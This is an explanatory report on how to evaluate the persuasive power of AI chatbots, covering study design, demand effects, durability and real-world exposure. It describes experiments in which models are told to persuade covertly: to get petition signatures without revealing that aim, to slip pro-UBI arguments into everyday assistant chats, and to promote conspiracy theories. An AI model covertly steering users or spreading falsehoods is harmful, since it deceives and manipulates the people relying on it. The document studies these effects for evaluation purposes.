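Tailoring probably explains little. When the researchers gave models a participant's initial rating and reasons, and in some experiments personal details, persuasion rose by only 0.43 points. But that estimate comes from conversations, where a model can learn about the person anyway. Tailoring might add more to a single message, but it made no clear difference to the messages in Argyle and colleagues' research.

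The topic or model may matter too, but the lead in the UK was similar for two OpenAI models, one tested on ten issues and the other on 697. The lead doesn't seem to depend on a single unusual issue.

### Comparisons across separate experiments

Because few studies compare the two formats directly, researchers may be inclined to compare conversations in one study with messages in another. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Overall, AI and human persuaders were about equally effective, differing by 0.02 SD. The results varied considerably between studies, and format seemed to explain part of the variation.

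Their analysis, however, answers a different question from the one an evaluator choosing a format would ask. Every study compared AI with human persuaders, so the effect of format in the analysis is:

(AI − human, in conversation) − (AI − human, in single messages)

This measure is zero if conversation makes AI and people more persuasive by the same amount, such as three points each, and positive if conversation helps AI more than it helps people.

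On its own, format made no significant difference (0.05 SD in favour of conversation, p = 0.53). When Hölbling and colleagues also adjusted for the AI model and the subject, the difference grew to 0.49 SD and became highly significant. They warn, with good reason, that this analysis may be overfitted, meaning it may describe chance features of a small dataset. It estimates six numbers from 12 results. All the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results came from single messages, and all the Claude results came from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics, so the data give little basis for separating the effect of format from the effects of model and subject.

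An older and much larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang had a different result. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it covered 121 experiments and found that AI influenced people's behaviour more than human communicators did in one-way communication but not in two-way. Much of what counted as AI in those experiments was very different from a current chatbot, so the two analyses don't really conflict.

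Comparisons with political advertising have a similar problem. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates during real election campaigns, and found larger effects on voters' preferences than researchers usually find for video advertisements. The result is important because preferences between well-known candidates are hard to shift, but it doesn't show that a conversation is more persuasive than an advertisement with the same content.

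The advertising figures come from other experiments, with other candidates, voters and questions, and often from earlier elections. Advertisements are also shorter than chats. If a six-minute chat moved voters by 4 points and a 30-second advertisement moved them by 1, the chat would have four times the effect per person, but the advertisement would have three times the effect per minute. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who would never agree to a chat. In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign voters in the same week to a chat, an advertisement or an unrelated activity, and ask them all the same questions afterwards. They would also have to say whether they were comparing effects per person, per minute or per pound spent.

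### Building a fair comparison

Comparing one short message with one long chat can answer a practical question, such as which of two existing products persuades people more. To find out why one works better, the evaluator needs intermediate conditions. The following table shows such conditions for the road-charge test, with invented results.

| What residents do | Average support afterwards | What the change from the row above reflects |
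|---|---|---|
| Chat about gardening | 51 | |
| Read a 200-word message about the charge | 54 | Brief exposure to the arguments |
| Read a long message with as many words and claims as a typical chat | 56 | More material and more reading time |
| Read the transcript of another resident's chat | 56 | Seeing objections and answers written for someone else |
| Chat about the charge | 57 | Replying, and getting answers to one's own points |

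The chat beats the short message by three points. Two of those points come from the extra material, which the city could also provide in a longer leaflet, and one comes from replying to what the person says.

In the transcript condition, which psychologists call a yoked control, each reader receives exactly what a live chat participant received. It matches the live chat on words, facts and order, which no newly written message can do. The evaluator should pair readers with transcripts at random and include the chats that ended after two messages, because using only the long, lively ones would give readers better material than the average participant saw. Using each transcript only once prevents a few unusual conversations from deciding the result.

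A drawback of transcripts is that if the resident ends by saying she now supports the charge, learning that a neighbour changed her mind may itself persuade the reader. Deleting her messages would remove that influence, but the model would then seem to be answering questions no one had asked. A reasonable compromise is to keep the transcripts whole and check whether those that end in agreement persuade readers more.

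The last row still combines two things, since a resident in a live chat both writes replies and gets answers that fit them. To separate these, the evaluator could ask another group to write down their main objection and then send each person one long message that answers it. If this group also ends up at 57, the relevance of the answer matters and the back-and-forth adds little. A group that typed replies the model never saw would isolate the effect of writing, but they would soon notice that something was wrong.

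Reading time will still vary. The evaluator should record it but not correct for it by comparing only participants who spent the same amount of time on the task. Someone who spends nine minutes on a leaflet is probably unusually interested in road charges, so that comparison would undo the random assignment. A better option is to set a minimum reading time or give the long message in parts with a pause between them.

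The evaluator should also ask residents in every condition the same questions about the charge, rather than rely on residents' impressions of the experience. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), which compared interactive and static material on recycling and public transport, found that the formats people felt were more persuasive were not necessarily the ones they remembered more from.

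Running every condition is expensive. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting the final one-point difference would take about 3,300 residents in each of the two groups. An evaluator with a smaller budget might drop the transcript condition and keep the long-message condition, because length is the most obvious alternative explanation and the easiest to match.

### Expert persuaders in text chat

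The best evidence on speed and length comes from an experiment in which every format was a conversation. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In the first three of four studies, the persuaders argued for UK policies, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a program.

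The table gives effects in points on a 0–100 scale. Each human group's effect is relative to a chat on a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

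The 56 debaters were serious opponents, and four of them were world champions. They helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI, read their old conversations with notes on how far each conversation had moved the other person, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. In the analysis used to judge the coaching, the AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

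The AI also wrote much faster and at greater length than the debaters. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. A typical conversation had six turns, so the AI could write about 1,800 words, compared with just over 300 from a debater. One AI reply was longer than the static message in the 2025 experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 55 words per reply. Its effect was 4.2 points smaller than that of the unrestricted AI, and it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The evidence therefore shows that AI can fit far more argument into the same chat, but not that it chooses better arguments than the best human persuaders when it has to work at their pace.

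The restriction changed speed and length together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Testing a slow AI with long messages and a fast AI with short ones would separate the two effects. The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. The researchers conclude that the number of claims probably accounts for much of AI's lead. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

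The tie complicates that explanation. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to a 54% increase, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or they made up the difference in some other way. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and included the restricted AI, human persuaders were 1.4 points ahead, though this was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Two formats that an evaluator has matched on the number of claims may still differ in the quality of the argument.

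The claims also do not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. A longer format gives a model more opportunity to make things up, so a comparison of formats should include a fact-check.

### Donations and professional canvassers

The canvassers in the third study worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the fourth study, canvassers from the firm and an AI asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

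That makes the AI about three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is a real choice, though an easy one, and persuasion may affect other actions, such as signing a petition, differently.

Neither canvasser study included an AI restricted to human speed and length. The 5.9-point lead on opinions and the larger donations could therefore reflect typing speed, skill or both. The canvassers also had to compose every message on the spot, because the chat system didn't let them paste in prepared text or start typing while the other person was writing. The researchers had good reason to block pasting, which would have let people use AI-written replies, but a real text campaign would have stock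 answers ready.

AI's lead over human persuaders in changing opinions shrank with time, as conversations' lead over single messages had in 2025. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

### From text to speech

The original title of the 2026 paper makes a claim about persuasion in general. In a later version, the researchers limited the title to text-based dialogue, which is what they tested. The change matters because typing slows people down more than speaking does. The debaters took 95 seconds, including reading time, to write 54 words, or about 34 words a minute. People usually speak at around 150 words a minute. An AI speaking aloud couldn't go much faster and still be understood, so it would lose most of its speed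 advantage.

If AI's lead depends on how much information it delivers, the lead should be smaller by voice. A canvasser on a doorstep can also see when someone is losing interest, and may benefit from being a person who took the trouble to come. But a speaking AI could have more facts at hand than any canvasser, and a human voice may add less than people expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study tested a speaking AI against a person.

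To test whether AI's lead over canvassers depends on the medium, researchers would need some canvassers and AI instances to make a case by telephone and others to make the same case by text. They could then compare AI's lead in the two media. A telephone study alone could show who is more persuasive by telephone, but if the AI did worse than in the 2026 experiments, the cause might be the new issues or participants. Face-to-face conversation is harder to test because researchers cannot hide which persuader is the machine. They can still compare canvassers in person with an AI on a phone or tablet, as long as they present the result as a comparison of two complete ways of campaigning.

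Until such results exist, the figures for text chat are good evidence about messaging apps, website chatbots and text campaigns between strangers. They are much weaker evidence about persuasion on doorsteps, in courtrooms or among friends, where persuaders can speak and often already have the listener's trust.

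## Choosing outcomes: opinions, actions and persistence

In most persuasion experiments, participants rate a statement at the start of a session and again at the end. The change in the rating is good evidence of what people say they think just after a chat. Evaluators often want to claim more, for instance that residents will still favour the road charge when the council votes on it, or that they will write to a councillor. A rating taken on the day supports neither claim by itself. AI conversations can get people to act, but the prompts that change opinions most may not produce the most action.

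### What else can move a rating

Some participants in the road-charge experiment may have moved their sliders to please the researchers. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants guess the hypothesis and help to confirm it. A comparison with the gardening group can't show how many people did this, because only those who discussed the charge could tell which answer the program was promoting.

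Direct tests in online surveys have mostly failed to find demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this made no difference to the results. Offering money for the expected answer changed some results, but not on average. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude in their review of the evidence, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that the likely impact of these effects is limited.

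Demand effects may be harder to rule out in persuasion chats. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, reports the objection that survey participants avoid giving the answer researchers seem to want only because they barely read the material. Someone who has typed replies for nine minutes has probably been reading. Mummolo and Peterson also suggest that participants struggle to work out the hypothesis when they see only one version of an experiment, but a chatbot that keeps arguing for the charge makes it obvious which answer the researchers hope for.

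*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) describes how an evaluator can check for experimenter demand by creating it on purpose. Just before the final rating, the evaluator tells some residents that the researchers expect high support and others that they expect low support. Suppose the road-charge group averages 57.5 with the first hint and 56.5 with the second, and the gardening group averages 51.5 and 50.5. The smallest difference between the groups is then 56.5 − 51.5 = 5 points, and the largest is 57.5 − 50.5 = 7. If the hints are at least as strong as any pressure participants already felt, the true effect is between 5 and 7 points.

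Remembering one's first answer tends to work in the opposite direction. A resident who recalls choosing 50 may stay near 50 to seem consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six known experiments on three samples totalling 13,163 people and randomly assigned each person to answer once or twice. Asking twice produced a smaller effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In one sample, telling Americans how little of the federal budget goes on foreign aid raised support by 11 points on a 0–100 scale when they answered once and by 7 when they answered twice.

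Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most experiments because it makes estimates much more precise. An earlier study, which they partly replicated, estimated that detecting an effect of 0.20 SD takes about 1,000 people with one rating but only 200 to 600 with two.

The last problem is that agreement may be momentary. The resident has just read a long case for the charge and has had no chance to hear its opponents' reply. Her rating may be sincere but fade within hours. No refinement of the same-day question can detect this, so the evaluator has to ask again later or observe what she does.

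### Signing a real petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign one of the petitions without revealing that aim. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

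Participants could then sign the petition. To do so, they had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed all these steps.

The persuasive chats raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, they also raised the average donation from participants' own bonuses by eight pence. The chats had an effect on a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organisation, but this depended partly on the child poverty petition and was no longer significant without it.

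The second study used newer models, some new petitions and a new set of persuasion strategies, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 has no single explanation. Both studies included a prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts about the issue. Its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16, so the new strategies probably can't account for the whole increase.

Signing rose more than support for the petitions did, although people often assume that opinions are easier to change than behaviour. Support rose by only 0.15 SD in the second study, while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 SD because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 points. Signing was also easy, and participants could do it to please the researchers. Measuring real behaviour therefore doesn't remove demand effects, although participants give up a little more by handing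 over an email address than by moving a slider.

### Testing the missing correlation

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no sign that the conditions that raised support most also produced the most signatures. If opinions drive signing, the two effects should rise together. The correlation between them was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They conclude that effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated, a stronger claim than these results justify.

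The sample size for such a correlation is the number of conditions, n. To get a 95% confidence interval, one converts r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin, and converts back:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with margin 1.96 / √(n − 3)

The interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for r = 0.05 and n = 15, and from −0.60 to 0.79 for r = 0.18 and n = 8. With eight conditions, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant. Having thousands of participants makes the estimate of each condition's effect more precise but doesn't increase the number of conditions.

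The effects on signing also differed too little between strategies to reveal much. In the second study they ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The researchers' test for differences between the strategies gave a statistic of 22.42, where chance alone would give about 7, so chance accounts for roughly 31% (7/22.42) of the variation among the eight estimates. That is enough to make a true correlation of 0.60 look like 0.50, even if the attitude effects contained no error.

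The first study was probably noisier. It had about 430 people in each condition, so the standard error of a condition's signing rate could be as high as 2.4 percentage points. The information prompt differed from the other prompts by only about one point.

If both studies estimate the same correlation, combining them gives about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. So the effects on opinion and on signing probably don't match closely, but a moderate relationship remains possible. Either way, nobody has shown that a ranking by opinion change predicts a ranking by signatures, and an evaluator who wants to rely on it would first have to show that it does.

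### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The comparison of prompts is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first study, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for the other prompts, but did no better on signatures. In the second, it was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for signing, where its effect was 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other seven strategies. With around 1,000 people per strategy, the standard error of that difference is at most 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers preregistered their analysis of the information prompt for the second study, whereas in the first it was exploratory.

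Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit the same pattern. In the first study, conditions in which people said they learned more had larger effects on support (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). The signing correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the effects on signing varied too little across conditions for anything to correlate strongly with them.

Information still worked, though. Even the worst strategy raised signing by 16.2 points, more than four-fifths of the average effect. The differences between strategies mattered far less than what they had in common, which may simply have been that people spent seven minutes on the cause before being asked to sign. The comparison group got the same request after a chat about something else. Adding a group that reads a short, neutral description of the petition before the request would show how much of the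 effect depends on a persuasive conversation.

In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among people who did. They relate this to political scientists' distinction between persuasion and mobilisation. For example, someone who already supports better treatment for pigs does not need new facts, but may never have come across the petition.

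They checked that this pattern did not arise because supporters had little room to move up the seven-point scale. But the pattern does not require two separate psychological mechanisms. Suppose people sign only when their support is above a certain level and signing is easy enough. Moving an opponent from 2 to 4 on the scale then produces no signature, despite the large change of opinion, while a small push to someone at 6 produces one. Opinion would strongly affect action, but average opinion change would still be a poor predictor of the number of signatures.

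Some evidence points the other way. In the donation contest between AI and canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinions more and raised more money, though only two kinds of persuader took part.

### Beliefs two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a change of mind can last. The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The comparison group talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

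Belief fell by about 20%. In the first of the two studies, the researchers asked participants to rate their belief again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from the rating immediately after the chat.

The exact figures need some care because *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected files in September 2026. The main analyses in these files cover 2,044 people and still show the reduction of about 20%, persisting for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy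 theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The original analysis includes a check that other evaluators should copy. In the first study, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. People who had returned to their starting belief might have been especially likely to drop out, so the researchers assumed that all dropouts had done so. With this assumption, the estimated effect was still 12.7 points, compared with 16.8 immediately after the chat.

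Changes in policy opinions have faded much faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs. In the British experiments on political proposals, 36% of the conversations' effect remained after a month. Nobody has shown why the two differ. A specific rebuttal may settle a factual question for good, while people keep hearing new arguments about a policy. Evaluators can't assume that effects on different topics fade at the same rate.

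Measuring persistence is also expensive. If an effect shrinks to 36% of its original size, detecting it takes almost eight times as many people (1/0.36²). The evaluator must also recontact the comparison group and recruit extra participants to allow for dropouts.

### Private beliefs and public posts

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, promoting the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version produced similar results. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before.

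These ratings could change greatly in one sitting. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chat, then fell to 10% after a second chat that corrected the first. This case was extreme, but in the first experiment the correction also lowered average belief to below its starting level.

The fourth experiment added a more public outcome. Before and after the chat, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published anything. The researchers counted participants as willing to spread the theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50 out of 100. The table shows the results when the model was instructed to promote the theory.

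| Model | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, although two came close. GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so its row reflects how often it will attempt such persuasion more than how well it would succeed. Averaged over all four models, debunking cut the share willing to post in favour by 23.9 points and raised the share willing to post against by 22.2. With Claude, promotion moved belief further than debunking did (23.2 points against 17.1) but had no clear effect on willingness to post in favour.

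Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that might be false than about believing it. They also argue that demand effects can't explain the results, because demand would have affected beliefs and posts equally. That assumption is doubtful. Composing a post in support of a conspiracy theory takes more effort than moving a slider to please a researcher, and it may feel embarrassing even when no one will see the post. Demand could therefore have inflated the belief ratings more than the posts.

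However, people whose belief changed more also tended to change what they would share, with correlations of 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking. This doesn't conflict with the petition results, because these correlations compare individuals and the near-zero ones compare whole conditions. People who become more convinced may be more likely to act even if the most convincing prompt isn't the one that gets the most people to act. Reports of a link between attitudes and behaviour should state whether the comparison is between individuals or between conditions.

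### Matching the outcome and the delay to the claim

An evaluation should measure the outcome its claim is about, after the delay the claim implies. That delay depends on when people would act in the situation the evaluator has named. If a chatbot shows a link to a petition, people sign at once, and the signature counts even if they change their minds the following week. If a referendum on the road charge is six weeks away, the relevant opinion is the one residents hold when they vote.

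| Claim about the model | What to measure | When | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shifts stated opinions | A rating before and after, against an unrelated chat | Same session | Supports no claim about later opinions or actions |
| It changes what people believe | The same rating, in both groups | After weeks or months | Much larger samples and people who drop out |
| It gets people to act | The act itself, or the closest real one | When the chance to act would arise | Larger samples, and usually only easy acts are practical |
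| It affects what people spread | Posts they write, and whether they would share them | Soon after the chat, and again later if possible | Stated willingness may differ from real posting |
| One prompt or model is better than another at producing action | The act, under every prompt or model | As for the act | A large group for each version |

Measuring actions takes larger samples than measuring opinions because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a rating and usually has no earlier measurement to compare it with. Suppose 30% of the gardening group would sign a petition for the road charge. Detecting a rise of five percentage points takes about 1,300 people in each group, while detecting a three-point rise on the support scale takes 360. When money is short, it is better to test two versions of the model on signatures with enough people than to test eight with too few.

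Opinion ratings are still worth collecting alongside actions, preferably with each person's starting opinion. They let the evaluator see whether a model is converting opponents or mobilising people who already agree, which a count of signatures can't show. But asking for a rating just before offering the petition may prompt people to act in line with their answer, so a random part of the sample should get the petition before the rating.

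Ethics prevents researchers from testing some claims. Before participants left the study, Costello and colleagues rightly corrected everyone a model had tried to mislead, so they could not find out whether the false beliefs would have lasted two months. Evaluators can follow up accurate persuasion, or persuasion on matters of opinion, for as long as participants will answer, but experiments of this kind probably cannot measure how long deliberately planted falsehoods last.

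## Measuring influence in ordinary use

Even an experiment that measures a real action after a realistic delay can leave out getting people's attention, which is a hard part of ordinary persuasion. In nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers paid people to read a message or discuss a topic. This method, called assigned exposure, is a sensible way to find out how well a model argues, but it doesn't measure how many people would have encountered the argument on their own.

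The problem is older than chatbots. In 1959 the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland published *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change*, about a puzzle in research on mass media. In experiments, a third to a half of an audience might change their opinions after a single message. But surveys of people who had followed an election campaign in the press and on the radio found that few had changed. Hovland thought the two findings were compatible. Experimenters had a captive audience, often a school class, while people at home mostly chose material they already agreed with. Experimenters also tended to pick issues on which opinions move easily, and to ask their questions soon after the message. (Today's "survey experiments", in which people chat with a model in the middle of an online questionnaire, belong with Hovland's experiments, despite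 the name.)

Political scientists often follow John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. For a whole population:

average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Suppose a chatbot raises support for the road charge by 6 points among residents who discuss the charge with it, and 3% of residents do. Average support across the city then rises by 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 points. A laboratory experiment estimates only the 6-point effect, and its estimate may not apply to the 3% of residents who use the chatbot this way. Residents who ask a chatbot about the charge without being paid to may care more about it than the volunteers did, which could make them harder to persuade or more eager for information.

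### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured both steps in the same group of people. They built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Participants who had a favourite assistant could import its notes on their preferences. Trust in the service rose slightly over the month.

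The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against their view on universal basic income when it could | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Single conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued against their view on universal basic income |

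Universal basic income (UBI) is a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is easy to bring up in conversations about work or money. They told the covert assistant to watch for such conversations and add one or two sentences arguing for UBI, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening arose, the assistant was to leave UBI out.

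Everyone answered three questions about UBI just before and just after the chat in the final survey. The first set of answers measures the effect of the eight weeks, and the second measures the effect of the single conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument by the assistant moved people 0.034 SD towards the side it argued, compared with 0.36 SD after one open conversation. When the researchers treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

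The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant in the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues preregistered (p = 0.025), but its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. Even if the covert effect were 0.069, the effect of the open conversation would be about five times as large.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and a list of suggested topics to the home page for all three groups. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each on average, but by the end only 60% of them had had one that mentioned UBI. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly two per person, and the researchers' classifier classified the assistant as arguing its assigned side in only about 1.2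 per person.

### Splitting the tenfold gap

The figure of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of being assigned to the covert assistant, including on people it never tried to persuade. To estimate its effect on the people it reached, one divides by the increase in exposure that the assignment caused. Among those who took the final survey, assignment raised the share who had met the argument at least once by 51 percentage points:

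0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD, using the unrounded figures

This is the complier average causal effect, the estimated effect on people who received the argument because of the group they were in. These people moved about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, so rarity alone does not explain the gap. The roughly tenfold gap (0.36/0.034) is the product of a factor of two, because the argument reached only half the group, and a factor of about five, because it had less effect on those it reached.

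The calculation assumes that the covert instruction affected opinions only through conversations that the classifier counted as persuasive. Some people saw UBI mentioned only in replies that did not clearly take the assigned side. If those replies also changed their opinions, the true effect per person reached is below 0.068. Dividing instead by 60%, the share who saw any mention, would give about 0.057. The calculation also assumes that being in the covert group did not prevent anyone from having a persuasive conversation they would have had in another group. That is safe enough, since only about 1% of people in the other groups had one.

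The factor of five is also imprecise. The confidence interval for 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136, so the open conversation might have been 2.6 times as effective as the covert argument on those it reached, or far more effective.

Hovland's list suggests possible explanations for the rest of the difference. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but many had last seen the covert argument weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed people who had recently written something that could have prompted the covert assistant to mention UBI, regardless of their group.

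| Most recent opening before the final survey | People | Effect of assignment (SD) | Effect on those reached (SD) | Open conversation's effect relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time or never | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 5.3 times |
| Within seven days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 4.1 times |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.14 | 2.6 times |

If these figures are right, delay accounts for about half of the factor of five. But people with a recent opening had selected themselves by talking about money or work, and the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the results. An earlier trial on the same service suggests slower fading. Participants in that trial were paid to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. The assistant moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced one, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.10 SD.

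The covert mentions were also short. Sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. However, people the covert assistant reached had an average of 2.7 persuasive conversations, so the total amount of argument may have differed less than that. A sentence or two at the end of advice about a household budget is easy to skip, whereas someone in the open conversation had to reply to the argument.

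Demand effects may also have inflated the 0.36 figure, which would make the gap smaller than it looks. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than the unrelated chat on "trying to persuade" them, so its aim was obvious.

Researchers could separate these explanations by holding the open conversation two weeks before asking the questions, or by inserting a 54-word mention just before the survey. The existing data can't show how much each difference contributes.

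The average gap also combines very different results for the two directions of argument. Among people who initially opposed UBI, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.057 SD and open conversation had an effect of 0.22 SD, about four times as large. Among initial supporters, the effects were 0.022 and 0.42 SD, the second about nineteen times as large. The assistant worked arguments for UBI into conversation more easily than arguments against it, and often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. These comparisons are exploratory and noisy, but they are a good reason not to treat "ten times" as a fixed conversion from laboratory results to real-world ones.

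### Could a determined company do better?

The experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should move easily. They paid people $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and added features that steered them towards economics. Participants raised abortion and immigration less often than money and work, so the assistant would have had fewer chances to persuade them on those issues, and their opinions would have been firmer.

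Other features of the study could have made persuasion harder. The prompt was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, which a company could do. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. They were also unusual, since fewer than one in a thousand of the nearly five million voters who received an invitation enrolled.

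A company that pushed harder would risk annoying its users. Even the restrained assistant made people slightly more likely to rate the service as biased and as trying to persuade them (by 0.12 to 0.13 SD), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing business would limit covert persuasion, and that outside auditors could detect it by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. But the evidence that companies would lose business is weak. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the service about as much. Participants were also paid $4 a week to use the service, which made them unlikely to abandon it, so the experiment could not show how many ordinary customers would leave.

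Some critics of laboratory studies point out that chatbots could be either more or less persuasive in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Laboratory participants talk once to a chatbot they have never used before. A regular user may have relied on the same assistant for years, and it may have stored details about her job, children and money worries. Advice from a familiar source is often more persuasive, and a company can repeat an argument through the assistant for months.

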